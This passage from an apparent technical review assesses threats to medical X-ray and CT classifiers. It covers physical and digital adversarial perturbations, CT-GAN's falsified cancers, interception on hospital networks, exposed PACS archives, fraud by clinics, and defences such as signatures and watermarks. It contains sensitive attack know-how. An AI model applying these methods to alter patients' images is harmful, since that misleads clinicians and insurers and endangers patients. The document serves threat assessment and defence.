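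## Where an altered image could enter

Several machines and many people handle an X-ray before a classifier reads it. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that this gives many potential attackers a chance to interfere, at many stages. An attacker could act on the patient, the detector, the hospital network, the archive, or a copy of the file that has left the hospital.

### The patient and the field of view

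To change an X-ray without tampering with a computer, someone has to put something in the beam. A patient might hide a thin sheet of material under a gown, or a staff member might fix one to the detector cover. The technologist's checks would stop most patients, but they wouldn't stop a clinic that wants the altered image, because it employs the technologist.

Physics also restricts what such a sheet can do. When X-rays of intensity $I_0$ enter a material of thickness $t$, the intensity that comes out in the original direction is

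$$I = I_0 e^{-\mu t},$$

where $\mu$, the attenuation coefficient, measures how strongly the material absorbs and scatters the rays. For soft tissue in a chest X-ray, $\mu$ is near 0.2 per centimetre. One extra millimetre of tissue-like material therefore multiplies the intensity by $e^{-0.02}$, or 0.98, a loss of about 2%.

The 2% loss per millimetre is the same whether the rays also pass through lung or bone. Once the software has taken the logarithm of the detector's values, this loss becomes a fixed change in pixel value, so a sheet of varying thickness acts much like the perturbation $\delta$. To compare this change with the budgets in digital experiments, suppose the finished image spreads a twentyfold range of intensities over the scale from 0 to 1. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so one millimetre changes a pixel by 0.02/3, or roughly 0.007. A change of 0.02 would take 3 millimetres.

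Added material can only remove X-rays from the beam, so on a normal display it can only make the image lighter. In the linear example, the attacker lowered the disease score by darkening some pixels and lightening others. If half the weights are negative, an attacker who can only lighten pixels gets half the effect, a shift of 0.5 instead of 1.0. The patient's score then falls from 0.8 to 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.57, so the classifier still reports the disease.

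A sheet that covers the whole chest could partly get round this limit. Automatic exposure control and contrast adjustment compensate for an even layer, so the thinner parts of an uneven sheet would look darker than average. But shifting pixel values by 0.02 in both directions would require a sheet up to 6 millimetres thick, which would be easier to find.

Scattered radiation weakens the pattern. Rays that change direction inside the body add a smooth haze to the image. If half the radiation at the detector is scatter, a 2% change in the direct beam becomes a 1% change in the total. The grid in front of the detector reduces scatter but does not eliminate it.

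Blur would hardly affect an attacker's pattern, because the pattern would have to be coarse anyway. The X-ray source has some width, so every edge has a soft border. With a source 1 millimetre wide at 180 centimetres from the detector, a pattern 25 centimetres in front of the detector gets a border of about 0.16 millimetres. When the software shrinks an image 43 centimetres wide to 224 pixels, each pixel covers about 1.9 millimetres, and the shrinking averages away any detail much finer than that.

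Position is harder to get right. Staff line up the spine and collarbones by eye, and a shift of 2 millimetres moves the pattern by a whole pixel. A sheet on the detector stays in the same place in the image while the anatomy moves from patient to patient. It would also appear in every patient's X-ray, and the next calibration might remove it as if it were uneven detector sensitivity. A sheet on the patient moves with the patient, but breathing and slipping clothes can still shift it relative to the anatomy.

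The manufacturer's processing then changes the pattern again, in a way that depends on the examination protocol. The attacker would have to know the protocol's settings, or use Athalye and colleagues' averaging method to find a pattern that works under many different settings.

Nobody appears to have published a test of such a pattern on a medical X-ray. The standard attacks change pixels directly, and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) notes that they can produce patterns unrelated to anatomy or to the way the image was taken. *Evaluation of the impact of physical adversarial attacks on deep learning models* (de Aguiar, Marcomini and colleagues, 2022) used digital attacks despite its title, adding gradient-sign perturbations to existing X-ray images. *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition* (2020) also worked digitally, calculating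 smooth changes in brightness that imitate a badly taken X-ray. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), a paper on defending against patches, states that medical patches can be made physically and can resemble scanner defects, citing earlier work.

Physical attacks on medical classifiers exist in visible light. In *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, Oda and Takemoto (2025) put transparent stickers printed with a calculated pattern on phone cameras. The stickers changed the results of real skin-cancer apps, with success rates reaching 50–80%. But X-ray imaging, unlike a phone app, has a technologist who can check the equipment, and ink that colours visible light has almost no effect on X-rays.

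The closest analogy comes from airport security. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) tried to hide knives and scissors from networks that detect them in baggage X-rays. Since X-rays don't capture an object's colour or surface texture, they searched for shapes that would mislead the networks. They scanned iron, aluminium and plastic plates of known thickness to learn how the machine turns thickness into colour in the image, built a simulation from those scans, and used a network's gradients to adjust the shape of a small object. They then printed 16 objects in iron, put them in boxes beside the prohibited items, and took 80 images with a commercial scanner.

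Liu and colleagues scored the networks by mean average precision, which is 100 for a detector that finds every item without false alarms. One network scored 91 on bags without the objects and 33 when the objects lay in the calculated positions. A small random shift and a rotation of up to 30° raised the score to 51, and random placement in the bag raised it to 76. Clutter probably caused some of the remaining loss, because in a digital test, objects with no calculated shape or position also lowered this network's score, from 74 to 68. The scanner's own detection software was a trade secret, so they tested networks they had trained themselves.

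The experiment shows that a solid object can carry an attack through an X-ray machine and works best when it stays where the attacker planned, which supports the view that fixed positioning helps an attacker who can get something into the beam. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method could also apply to hospital examinations, but a piece of iron that goes unnoticed among laptops and headphones would be conspicuous on a chest X-ray. Even patches that exist only in the image file are often obvious, according to *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*.

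### The detector and its software

The computer attached to the detector turns raw values into an image, and anyone who controls that computer can alter an X-ray before another copy exists. The attacker could be an engineer who services the machine, a supplier who ships an infected update, or an intruder who has reached the hospital's internal network.

Most of the research concerns CT, in which a computer reconstructs slices of the body from X-ray measurements taken at many angles. *Know Your Enemy* (2018), a study of attacks on imaging devices, warned that someone who controlled the reconstruction computer could add or remove a tumour, or attach a scan to the wrong patient. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2024) calculated small changes to the raw measurements that damaged the reconstructed image everywhere or only around a chosen spot. It also noted that such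 an attack could make an ordinary classifier fail without visibly changing the reconstruction.

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) describes an attack on MRI that searches for a slight rotation during acquisition that has the same effect as adding a perturbation to the raw data.

A plain X-ray needs no reconstruction, but a change to the raw values would pass through both rounds of processing and look like normal output from the machine. An attacker could also change the image after processing. Controlled capture offers little protection, because calibration and quality checks use test objects to detect a general fall in quality and would probably miss a small change made only to certain patients' images.

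The difficulty for an attacker is gaining access, though this may be easier than it should be. According to *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), the US Department of Homeland Security in 2018 disclosed weaknesses in one manufacturer's CT scanners that took little skill to exploit, and scanners rarely receive software updates.

### The hospital network

When the X-ray leaves the machine, an intruder on the network can intercept the file and pass on an altered one. Mirsky and colleagues tested this in a working hospital, with its permission. They took 30 seconds to connect a small device between a CT scanner's workstation and the PACS, and operated it from a waiting room about 20 metres away. Then they scanned a medical dummy and captured the scan as it crossed the network. The scanner sent the file twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that should have encrypted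 it but did not. Within ten minutes, the device had also collected the login details of more than 27 staff members.

The researchers reported this to the hospital and the company that supplied its PACS software. The company, which had more than 2,000 installations, replied that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". Some old equipment does not support encryption, and some hospitals believe they don't need it on a network not directly connected to the internet. The test covered one hospital and is now more than seven years old, but the company's answer suggests that the hospital was not unusual at the time.

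An attacker who can alter an image file still needs a way to work out which changes will fool the classifier. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, point out that hospital classifiers are usually commercial products, so an attacker could buy a copy and try to extract the weights. Without the weights, the attacker would have to design the changes on a substitute model and rely on them also fooling the hospital's classifier. Levy and colleagues still consider a digital attack much easier than a physical one, and controlling how the X-ray is taken does not prevent it.

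### The falsified nodules in *CT-GAN*

Intruders who can change the file can also change what it shows. Mirsky and colleagues built software that can add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it. The software uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one makes images and the other classifies images as real or generated. Despite the name, this technique is unrelated to adversarial perturbations. It produces a falsified image, so *Filtered-ViT* is mistaken in describing the work as "adversarial noise".

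The software cuts a small cube out of the scan and blanks its centre. A network fills the gap to fit the surrounding anatomy, then the software adds noise to match the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back. The network that adds cancer was trained on 169 real nodules between 10 and 16 millimetres across, which the team rotated, flipped and shifted to make 11,323 examples. A separate network, trained on spots under 3 millimetres, removes cancer.

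Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. A program that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer analyzed the same scans.

| What was in the scan, and the answer counted | Scans | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added: reported cancer | 30 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
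| Cancer removed: reported no cancer | 30 | 28 | 27 | 26 | 26 |
| Genuine, no cancer: reported no cancer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Genuine, cancer: reported cancer | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

By these counts, the radiologists accepted 99% of the added cancers and missed 90% of the removed ones. The paper gives higher figures for removal, 94% in its introduction and 95.8% in its results. It also reports that the program misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered, but its table shows that the program still found cancer in 4 of the 30 removal cases.

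The radiologists thought all the patients with added cancer needed follow-up, and a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one noticed anything odd, which was noise where the software had removed a nodule.

The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The added cancers still fooled them 60% of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 70% according to its results section. For removed cancers, the figures were 87% and 90% respectively. The radiologists also called some genuine nodules fake. Cruder forgeries, made by pasting ready-made nodules into ten healthy scans, were much less successful. The one radiologist who looked at them identified all ten, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans as fake.

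The study tested three radiologists, all with fewer than eight years of experience. Mirsky and colleagues argued that adding more would probably not change the results because the three agreed so closely, but that agreement does not show how other radiologists would do. The study also tested CT scans, not plain X-rays, though the team expected the method to extend easily to flat images.

The study shows that both steps of the attack are possible, but nobody carried out the whole attack on a patient. The radiologists read scans from a public research collection, and the scan in the hospital was of a dummy. Some reports wrongly described the two steps as a single attack. For example, Fischer (2019), in *Researchers orchestrate malware attack to expose imaging vulnerabilities*, wrote that the researchers hacked the hospital and then added and removed cancers there.

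The results support the argument that an intruder who wants a patient to get the wrong treatment does not need an adversarial perturbation, because the falsified scans misled both the radiologists and the program.

### The archive

The PACS stores the hospital's images. According to Levy and colleagues, a workstation might give an attacker access to one machine's images or one doctor's patients, while the central server gives access to all the hospital's images. A dishonest administrator may already have that access. Mirsky and colleagues cite a Verizon report that traced 56% of cyberattacks on health care to insiders.

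In a hospital like the one in Mainz, where the classifier returns its results within minutes, an intruder who alters the stored image later does not change those results. The alteration matters only if someone runs a classifier on the image again, for example to measure a tumour's growth or to analyse a drug trial. To affect the original reading, the intruder would need software that automatically alters new images as they arrive.

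Some archives can be reached from the internet. Mirsky and colleagues searched a public index of connected devices and found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers. Levy and colleagues cite a report that a billion medical images were at risk in 2020 because of exposed PACS networks. These figures are several years old, and they don't show how many of the servers let a stranger change an image. A server that appears in an index may still require a password, and a flaw that lets someone copy files does not always let them replace any.

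### Files that leave the hospital

Hospitals and clinics send X-rays to insurers, drug companies and radiologists who work elsewhere. They send many of them over the internet, and patients still carry some on disc. Anyone who handles the file on the way could edit it, and the recipient often has no original to compare it with.

The sender is the most worrying attacker here, and controlled capture does not prevent senders from altering images. A clinic that submits an altered X-ray with a claim does not need to break into anything, and patients could do something similar. Mirsky and colleagues imagine someone who buys disability insurance, stages an accident and adds a small bleed to their own brain scan. They expected such frauds to target small clinics, which are easier to attack than hospitals. Levy and colleagues suggest that a patient might also exaggerate a fracture to get treated sooner.

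### What has happened so far

Criminals do attack hospitals. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports at least 289 cybersecurity incidents at health care providers in the European Union in 2024, more than in any other essential sector. In the United States, the FBI counted 182 data breaches and 460 ransomware attacks on health care organisations in 2025. These figures cover health care as a whole. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), told Healthcare in Europe that there are no published data on successful attacks on radiology departments specifically. He also said that such attacks have risen exponentially since 2000, but that claim is hard to verify without data.

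Papers on adversarial attacks often cite data breach figures. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, calls radiology a prime target and mentions the nearly 50 million patient records exposed in US breaches in 2022. But stealing a record or locking a server is very different from altering an image. The breaches show that criminals can get into systems that hold patient records, but not that anyone has tampered with an X-ray.

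There appears to be no public report of anyone deliberately altering a patient's image to mislead a classifier. Levy and colleagues consider the threat real, citing breaches and tests by researchers. In 2021, *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* said that adversarial attacks had so far interested mainly computer scientists, but predicted that real attackers would appear.

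The strength of the lack of reported attacks as evidence depends on how often an attack would come to light. Suppose $N$ attacks happen in a year, each with a small, independent chance $q$ of being discovered and published. The chance of hearing about none of them is then about $e^{-Nq}$. With 100 attacks and $q$ = 1%, this is 37%, so a year without reports would not be surprising. With $q$ = 10%, it is less than 1 in 20,000.

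A perturbed X-ray in an insurer's files could easily go unnoticed, because few people are looking for one and the attacker, unlike a ransomware criminal, has no reason to reveal the attack. Falsified images might be discovered more often, since a surgeon could find healthy tissue where the scan showed a tumour, but doctors would probably blame an ordinary error. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against frequent, clumsy attacks but weak evidence against rare, careful ones. It is also a poor basis for predicting future attacks. If few insurers pay claims based on a classifier's output, fraudsters have had little reason to try.

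### Hashes, signatures, encryption and watermarks

Several measures can reveal that an image has changed, whatever kind of alteration the attacker used. The simplest is to store a hash of the file at capture, as Finlayson and colleagues proposed. A hash helps only if the attacker cannot replace it along with the image. To guard against this, the X-ray machine can digitally sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check which machine signed the file and whether any pixel has changed since.

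The DICOM standard already has a place for digital signatures. Mirsky and colleagues called them the best way to detect tampering, but had never seen one in use in a PACS. Because the standard covers data integrity, Schneier (2019) went too far in *Maliciously Tampering with Medical Imagery* when he doubted that the medical device industry had thought about it at all. But signatures can't reveal tampering unless someone creates and checks them.

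Signatures also have technical limits. If malware on the machine alters the image before signing, the signature will still be valid. A legitimate change, such as compressing the image or converting it to PNG for a classifier, creates a new file that no longer matches the old signature. The software can check the signature before converting the image, but unless it signs the new file, the image is unprotected between the check and the classifier.

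Encrypted transfer, when it works, stops an intruder on the network from reading the file or changing it unnoticed. It did not work in the hospital that Mirsky and colleagues tested. Encrypted transfer also doesn't protect the file before it is sent or after it arrives, so someone with access to the server that stores it can still edit it.

A watermark is a hidden signal in the pixels that breaks when someone edits them. It can show where the edit is, and it stays with the image even if the header is lost. But it adds noise to the image. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used one. They also tried a method that looks for breaks in a camera's natural noise pattern, but it did not work on their falsified CT scans without adjustment because reconstruction changes the noise.

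Levy and colleagues got past five published defences that change the classifier itself, and they recommend signatures and better network security over such changes. Hospitals may be slow to adopt these measures. Yisroel Mirsky told Fischer that he did not expect health care to match the security of other industries soon, because replacing systems in constant use is difficult and expensive.

All these measures work best when the hospital wants its images to be genuine. If a clinic is the attacker, encryption protects the altered file on its way to the insurer. If the clinic controls the signing key, it can edit the X-ray and then sign it. It could also send an unsigned file and say that its machine is too old to sign.

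An insurer could close some of these gaps by accepting only signatures from a key that the manufacturer has sealed inside the machine, and by requiring the machine to send it the hash at the moment of exposure. The clinic could then no longer edit the file undetected. It could still X-ray a different patient or try a physical attack by placing an object in the beam, though nobody has shown that such an attack works on a medical X-ray. The rule would exclude clinics with older equipment, so it might be hard to introduce.

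### Laws and professional guidance

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has covered new applications for connected medical devices since March 2023. It requires manufacturers to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, provide software updates, and list the device's software components. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, revised in June 2025, explains what to submit and recommends controls such as authentication and data integrity checks. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes model evasion, meaning inputs designed to produce a wrong classification, among the threats a manufacturer should consider. Guidance is not binding, and the law generally does not apply to machines that hospitals already own.

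Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is more explicit. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. Most software that diagnoses disease from X-rays would count as high-risk, because it is a medical device that needs outside approval. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed these requirements to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices.

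Article 15 requires resistance to "unauthorised third parties", which describes a hacker better than a clinic that uses the system with permission. The American and European rules also apply mainly to device makers and do not require an insurer to check whether a clinic's X-ray is genuine.

The American College of Radiology and SIIM published cybersecurity guidelines for hospitals in 2025, and four co-authors presented them at SIIM's annual meeting in 2026. Healthcare in Europe reports that they recommended physical, technical and administrative safeguards, including continuous network monitoring, regular staff training, and checking every disc or USB stick before loading it. SIIM's *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats*, a notice for a webinar on the guidelines, lists data integrity among the risks, along with patient safety and keeping services running. The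 US Department of Health and Human Services had already warned hospitals about altered images in *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), a briefing based on *CT-GAN*.

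## How well attacks work on X-ray classifiers

An attacker who can alter an image file still has to find a change that fools the classifier. This was easy in the first chest X-ray experiments, but the attacker knew a lot about the classifier. In later studies the attacker knew less, and the results varied much more.

### The pneumothorax experiment

In a paper that first appeared in 2018, Finlayson and colleagues built a classifier to distinguish chest X-rays that show a pneumothorax from those with no finding. They started with a ResNet-50, a common network design, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They then trained it further on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of about 112,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept about 15% of the patients for testing. They attacked the classifier with projected gradient descent (20 steps,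 with a budget of 0.02) and with adversarial patches.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered X-rays | 94.9% | 0.937 |
| Perturbed X-rays, white-box | 0% | 0.000 |
| Perturbed X-rays, black-box | 15.1% | 0.014 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0% | 0.000 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 9.7% | 0.004 |
| Ordinary image patch | 92.1% | 0.539 |

The last row is a control. The researchers took the image that the classifier most confidently gave the answer they wanted, and pasted it onto the test X-rays at the same scale as the adversarial patch. Accuracy hardly fell, but the AUROC dropped almost to the level of random guessing. This can happen when most of the test X-rays are healthy, because a classifier that calls nearly everything healthy is usually right. The ordinary patch therefore made the classifier worse, though much less than the adversarial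 patch did.

The classifier's confidence averaged 96.1% on unaltered X-rays and 100% on those perturbed in the white-box attack. A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a radiologist would therefore not have caught the perturbed images.

In another early test, Taghanaki and colleagues also fooled two other network designs every time, according to Ghamizi and colleagues' review of 16 papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. An attacker who has the weights of an undefended classifier would probably succeed.

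The black-box figures are harder to interpret because this attacker was well informed, using a substitute model with the same architecture as the target. The results also varied between tasks, as the same method cut accuracy to 0.01% on eye photographs but only to 37.9% on skin photographs.

### Attacks through a substitute model

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) write in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* that most earlier black-box studies gave the substitute model the same training images and preprocessing as the target. Their own experiments varied what the two models had in common. The attacker could not send the target any images, so every attack had to be built on the substitute and transfer to the target.

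For the X-ray part of the study, they trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks to recognize 14 diseases in ChestX-ray14. They tried budgets from 0.01 to 0.06 and chose 0.02 for the main tests. Their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so this is half the size of a 0.02 budget on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, they could see a subtle difference when they put an altered X-ray beside the original. At the same budget, changes to eye photographs and microscope images were almost invisible.

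The researchers tested whether the attack did more than add noise by moving each perturbation's pixel values to random positions. The shuffled perturbations left the average AUROC at 0.75, the same as for unaltered X-rays. The original perturbations lowered it to 0.55 with the fast gradient sign method and 0.57 with projected gradient descent. As in the linear example, the arrangement of the changes mattered far more than their size.

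They then compared networks that started from ImageNet weights ("pretrained") with networks that started from random weights. The last two columns show the target's AUROC under attack, averaged over both attack methods and both designs.

| Target, with its AUROC on unaltered X-rays | Substitute | Same design | Different design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 0.78 | Pretrained | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Pretrained, 0.78 | Random start | 0.55 | 0.59 |
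| Random start, 0.75 | Random start | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Random start, 0.75 | Pretrained | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The attack did the most harm when the target and the substitute had the same design and were both pretrained, as in Finlayson and colleagues' experiment. Bortsova and colleagues think this is because pretrained networks keep some of what they learned from photographs, and so separate healthy from diseased images in similar ways. The results for other image types fit this explanation. Pretraining improved the eye classifiers the most, and attacks between pretrained eye classifiers of the same design lowered the AUROC from 0.94 to 0. Pretraining did not improve the microscope classifiers, and it made attacks transfer less well between them.

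Training the substitute on different images from the target also weakened the attack. The researchers split the development images in two, trained the target on one half and the substitute on the other, and started both from random weights. When the two models had the same design, the target's AUROC under attack rose from 0.48 to 0.56. When the substitute had a different design and about half as many training images as the target, the AUROC was 0.69, not far below the 0.75 for unaltered X-rays.

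Both halves came from the same NIH collection, so a manufacturer's private images from other hospitals would probably differ more from the attacker's. On this evidence, an outsider who builds a substitute model could have trouble fooling a commercial classifier. But someone who buys a copy of the product, or a clinic that sees its outputs all year, knows much more than the attacker in these tests.

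Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems consider unusual designs, avoid pretraining and public data where this does not reduce accuracy much, and publish fewer details about how they built the system. Levy and colleagues are more sceptical of secrecy as a defence. Secrecy can also withhold some of the details hospitals need to judge whether a classifier suits their patients. Bortsova and colleagues partly address this problem, as they would still have developers publish how they evaluated a system and on what data.

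### One perturbation for many images

Projected gradient descent makes a new perturbation for each X-ray, so an intruder altering images as they cross a hospital network would have to repeat the calculation every time. With a universal perturbation, the attacker instead calculates one faint pattern in advance and adds it to every image.

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested universal perturbations on classifiers for skin cancer, diabetic retinopathy and pneumonia, using seven network designs. They found the classifiers vulnerable and regard these perturbations as a more realistic danger than the simpler attacks in earlier studies.

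An attacker might not need medical images to make the pattern, either. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, calculated universal perturbations from everyday photographs and used them against medical classifiers initialized with pretrained weights. Keeping patients' images private therefore protects less than it seems to. Whether the attacker can get the classifier's weights or build a good substitute is a separate question.

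Among digital attacks, fixed positioning seems most likely to help those that use a single pattern on thousands of chest X-rays. The pattern might work better if the heart and lungs are always in roughly the same place. But Hirano and colleagues compared diseases and network designs and did not compare well-positioned X-rays with badly positioned ones, so their results don't show whether positioning makes a difference.

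### Whether medical classifiers are easier to fool

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) found that white-box attacks on chest X-rays, eye photographs and skin photographs needed smaller perturbations than attacks on everyday photographs.

They gave two main reasons. Some medical images are full of fine biological texture, where a small change in a pixel has a large effect on the loss. The more important reason, in their view, is that developers use networks designed for huge collections of photographs on simpler medical tasks. These networks have so much spare capacity that they can fit their training images in a way that makes the loss rise steeply when an image changes slightly.

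Neither reason involves how the patient stands or how staff set the exposure, so even if medical classifiers are easier targets, this is not evidence that controlled capture is the cause. A smaller or better-suited network might reduce the problem.

Bortsova and colleagues doubt that the finding applies to an attacker without the model's weights. In their transfer tests, perturbations became visible before they worked well. They also point out that perturbations of the same size can be more noticeable in some kinds of image than in others. An X-ray classifier might therefore fail at a smaller perturbation than a photograph classifier without being easier to attack secretly, if changes of that size are easier to see on an X-ray.

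### How the choice of test changes the verdict

All 16 papers that Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed used just one collection of chest X-rays, and nine of them tested only one network design. Nine also reduced the task to a yes-or-no answer, although a patient can have several diseases at once. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore ran a broader test, with seven classifiers and images from three collections: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest. For the main comparisons, they allowed each attack 25 steps and limited the change to the image to 1/255, about a fifth of the 0.02 limit that Finlayson and colleagues used.

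Each classifier received two scores. The top-one score is how often its highest-ranked disease matched the highest-ranked disease in the correct answer. The top-three score is the share of diseases that the top three in each ranking had in common. Which classifier did best depended on the score. On perturbed ChestX-ray14 images, a classifier trained on that collection had the highest top-one score, 15.4% on average, while a classifier trained on a mixture of collections had the highest top-three score, 35.6%.

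The results also depended on the test images. The classifier trained on ChestX-ray14 had a top-one score of 34.4% on perturbed CheXpert images and 3.3% on perturbed PadChest images. DenseNet-121 scored higher than ResNet-50 on one collection but lower on another.

Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of 100% success are "far from true", but their figures do not quite establish this. A lower success rate would not be surprising with a budget five times smaller. They also give no top-one score for unaltered images, so readers cannot tell how much of each low score the attack caused. The score also has no clear meaning for a healthy chest, because every disease label is then zero and none ranks first.

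The missing baseline matters most for judging transfer. The classifier trained on ChestX-ray14 scored 13.8% when the researchers calculated perturbations on it directly, and 15.7% to 15.8% when they calculated them on classifiers trained on other collections. Perturbations could transfer almost perfectly between classifiers trained on different hospitals' images, which would be hard to reconcile with Bortsova and colleagues' results. Or the perturbations could have had very little effect, and the classifier's score was already low without them.

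Another result suggests that the search for perturbations, or the score itself, was unreliable. When the researchers raised the budget, the top-three score under attack fell, as expected, but the top-one score rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a thorough search should never do worse with it. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 search steps were too few.

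Their strongest point is that a success rate counting every wrong label equally can hide the errors a patient or an insurer would care about most. Some diseases often occur together, so confusing them may do little harm, while other mistakes would send a patient for the wrong treatment. When they aimed the attack at combinations of diseases that rarely occur together, the ChestX-ray14 classifier's top-one score fell from 13.8% to about 3%.

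### Attacks that try to look like X-rays

Gradient attacks can leave a fine grain across an X-ray that no scanner would produce. Two 2026 studies tried to make altered images more plausible and reached different conclusions about whether such attacks can work.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* used Stable Diffusion, a network that generates pictures by removing noise, guided by a text prompt. The method adds noise to a real X-ray and has Stable Diffusion rebuild it. The attacker adjusts how the system represents the prompt until the rebuilt X-ray fools the classifier. These adjustments require the classifier's gradients, so this is a white-box attack.

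On a task with several diseases, the attack lowered the AUROC of three network designs from about 0.8 to between 0.44 and 0.49. The rebuilt images also stayed closer to the originals than images altered by gradient-based attacks. Their structural similarity to the originals averaged 0.91 (1 means identical), compared with 0.81 for projected gradient descent and 0.52 for the fast gradient sign method.

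Older attacks did suspiciously badly in the study's tests, which weakens its claim that its own attack is stronger. Projected gradient descent lowered one ResNet's AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745 on atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), whereas Finlayson and colleagues had used the same method to bring a ResNet-50 down to an AUROC of 0. The study also gives no results for X-rays that Stable Diffusion rebuilt without trying to fool the classifier, so some of the damage may come from the rebuilding itself.

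Some of the changes were medically relevant. A clinician gave the same reading before and after the attack for 95.9% of the atelectasis images, but for only 73.8% of the images in the task with several diseases. In the remaining quarter, the method had apparently altered something that mattered to the diagnosis, so those images are closer to falsified ones, and a classifier may be right to change its answer on them.

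Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging*, set a stricter limit. They searched for perturbations that changed a model's output while keeping the Fréchet Radiomic Distance at or below 0.05. This distance measures how much altered images differ from real ones in their radiomic features, which are measurements of texture, structure and brightness patterns. Across several medical imaging models, perturbations within this limit consistently failed to have a meaningful effect.

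Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that realism inherently limits attacks. This conclusion is uncertain because their search method can miss perturbations that a gradient-based search would find. The method moved a swarm of candidate perturbations towards the best ones found so far, without using gradients.

### Research networks and hospital products

None of these chest X-ray experiments attacked a product that a regulator had cleared for clinical use. Researchers trained or downloaded the networks, mostly from the same few designs and public collections. Success rates may differ for commercial software, which might combine several networks, reject unusual images or prepare them in an undisclosed way. Real products are not necessarily safer, though, as the sticker attacks on skin-cancer apps showed.

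The experiments also provide little evidence about newer kinds of model, such as foundation models and vision-language models. Foundation models are large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Vision-language models take in both images and text and can draft radiology reports. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* names vision-language systems as possible further targets but does not test any.

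The results on pretraining give some reason for concern about foundation models. If many manufacturers adapt the same public model, their products will share a starting point, much like the ImageNet networks that Bortsova and colleagues tested. An attacker could download that model and use it to build a substitute. The ImageNet experiments cannot show how well attacks would transfer to these products, because that would depend on how much each manufacturer changes the model.

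### Resizing, rounding and compression

Finlayson and colleagues argued that standardized image capture makes an attacker's job easier. When an attacker alters a finished image file, the main obstacle is the software between the file and the network. Experiments often leave this software out. Bortsova and colleagues, for example, state that they assume the altered image goes directly into the network.

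An attacker who knows how the software shrinks X-rays can easily overcome the shrinking. Suppose a stored X-ray measures 2,240 × 2,240 pixels, and the software averages each 10 × 10 block to make the 224 × 224 image that the network receives. To raise one pixel in the smaller image by 0.02, the attacker raises all 100 stored pixels in its block by 0.02. Averaging would largely remove a perturbation with a pattern finer than the blocks.

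Now suppose the software first crops five columns of pixels from the left edge, which the attacker did not expect. Each pixel the network receives now comes half from the intended block and half from its neighbour. If neighbouring blocks have unrelated signs, the neighbours' contributions mostly cancel each other, and the attack in the linear example moves the score by about 0.5 instead of 1.0, which is too little to hide the disease. If the detector's pixels are a tenth of a millimetre wide, cropping half a millimetre would defeat this attack.

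The attacker could use larger blocks, or search for a perturbation that works under many crops. As the road-sign debate showed, a perturbation generally has to be larger to withstand more transformations.

Rounding is a smaller obstacle, because converting a file to 256 grey levels changes each pixel by at most half a level, or about 0.002, a tenth of a perturbation budget of 0.02. The rounding errors go in both directions and mostly cancel, like the random noise in the linear example. Contrast adjustment can help the attacker. Software that stretches half of the stored range over the full scale doubles the perturbation along with the differences in anatomy.

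*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* tested compression and blurring as defences on one network, which had an AUROC of 0.799 on unaltered X-rays. Projected gradient descent lowered the AUROC to 0.496, and JPEG compression of the attacked images raised it to 0.533, recovering about 12% of the loss. For the other three attacks, compression recovered 6% or less. Blurring recovered about 5% at most. The study does not report how strong the compression was. Heavier compression might remove more of the perturbation but would also remove more medical detail.

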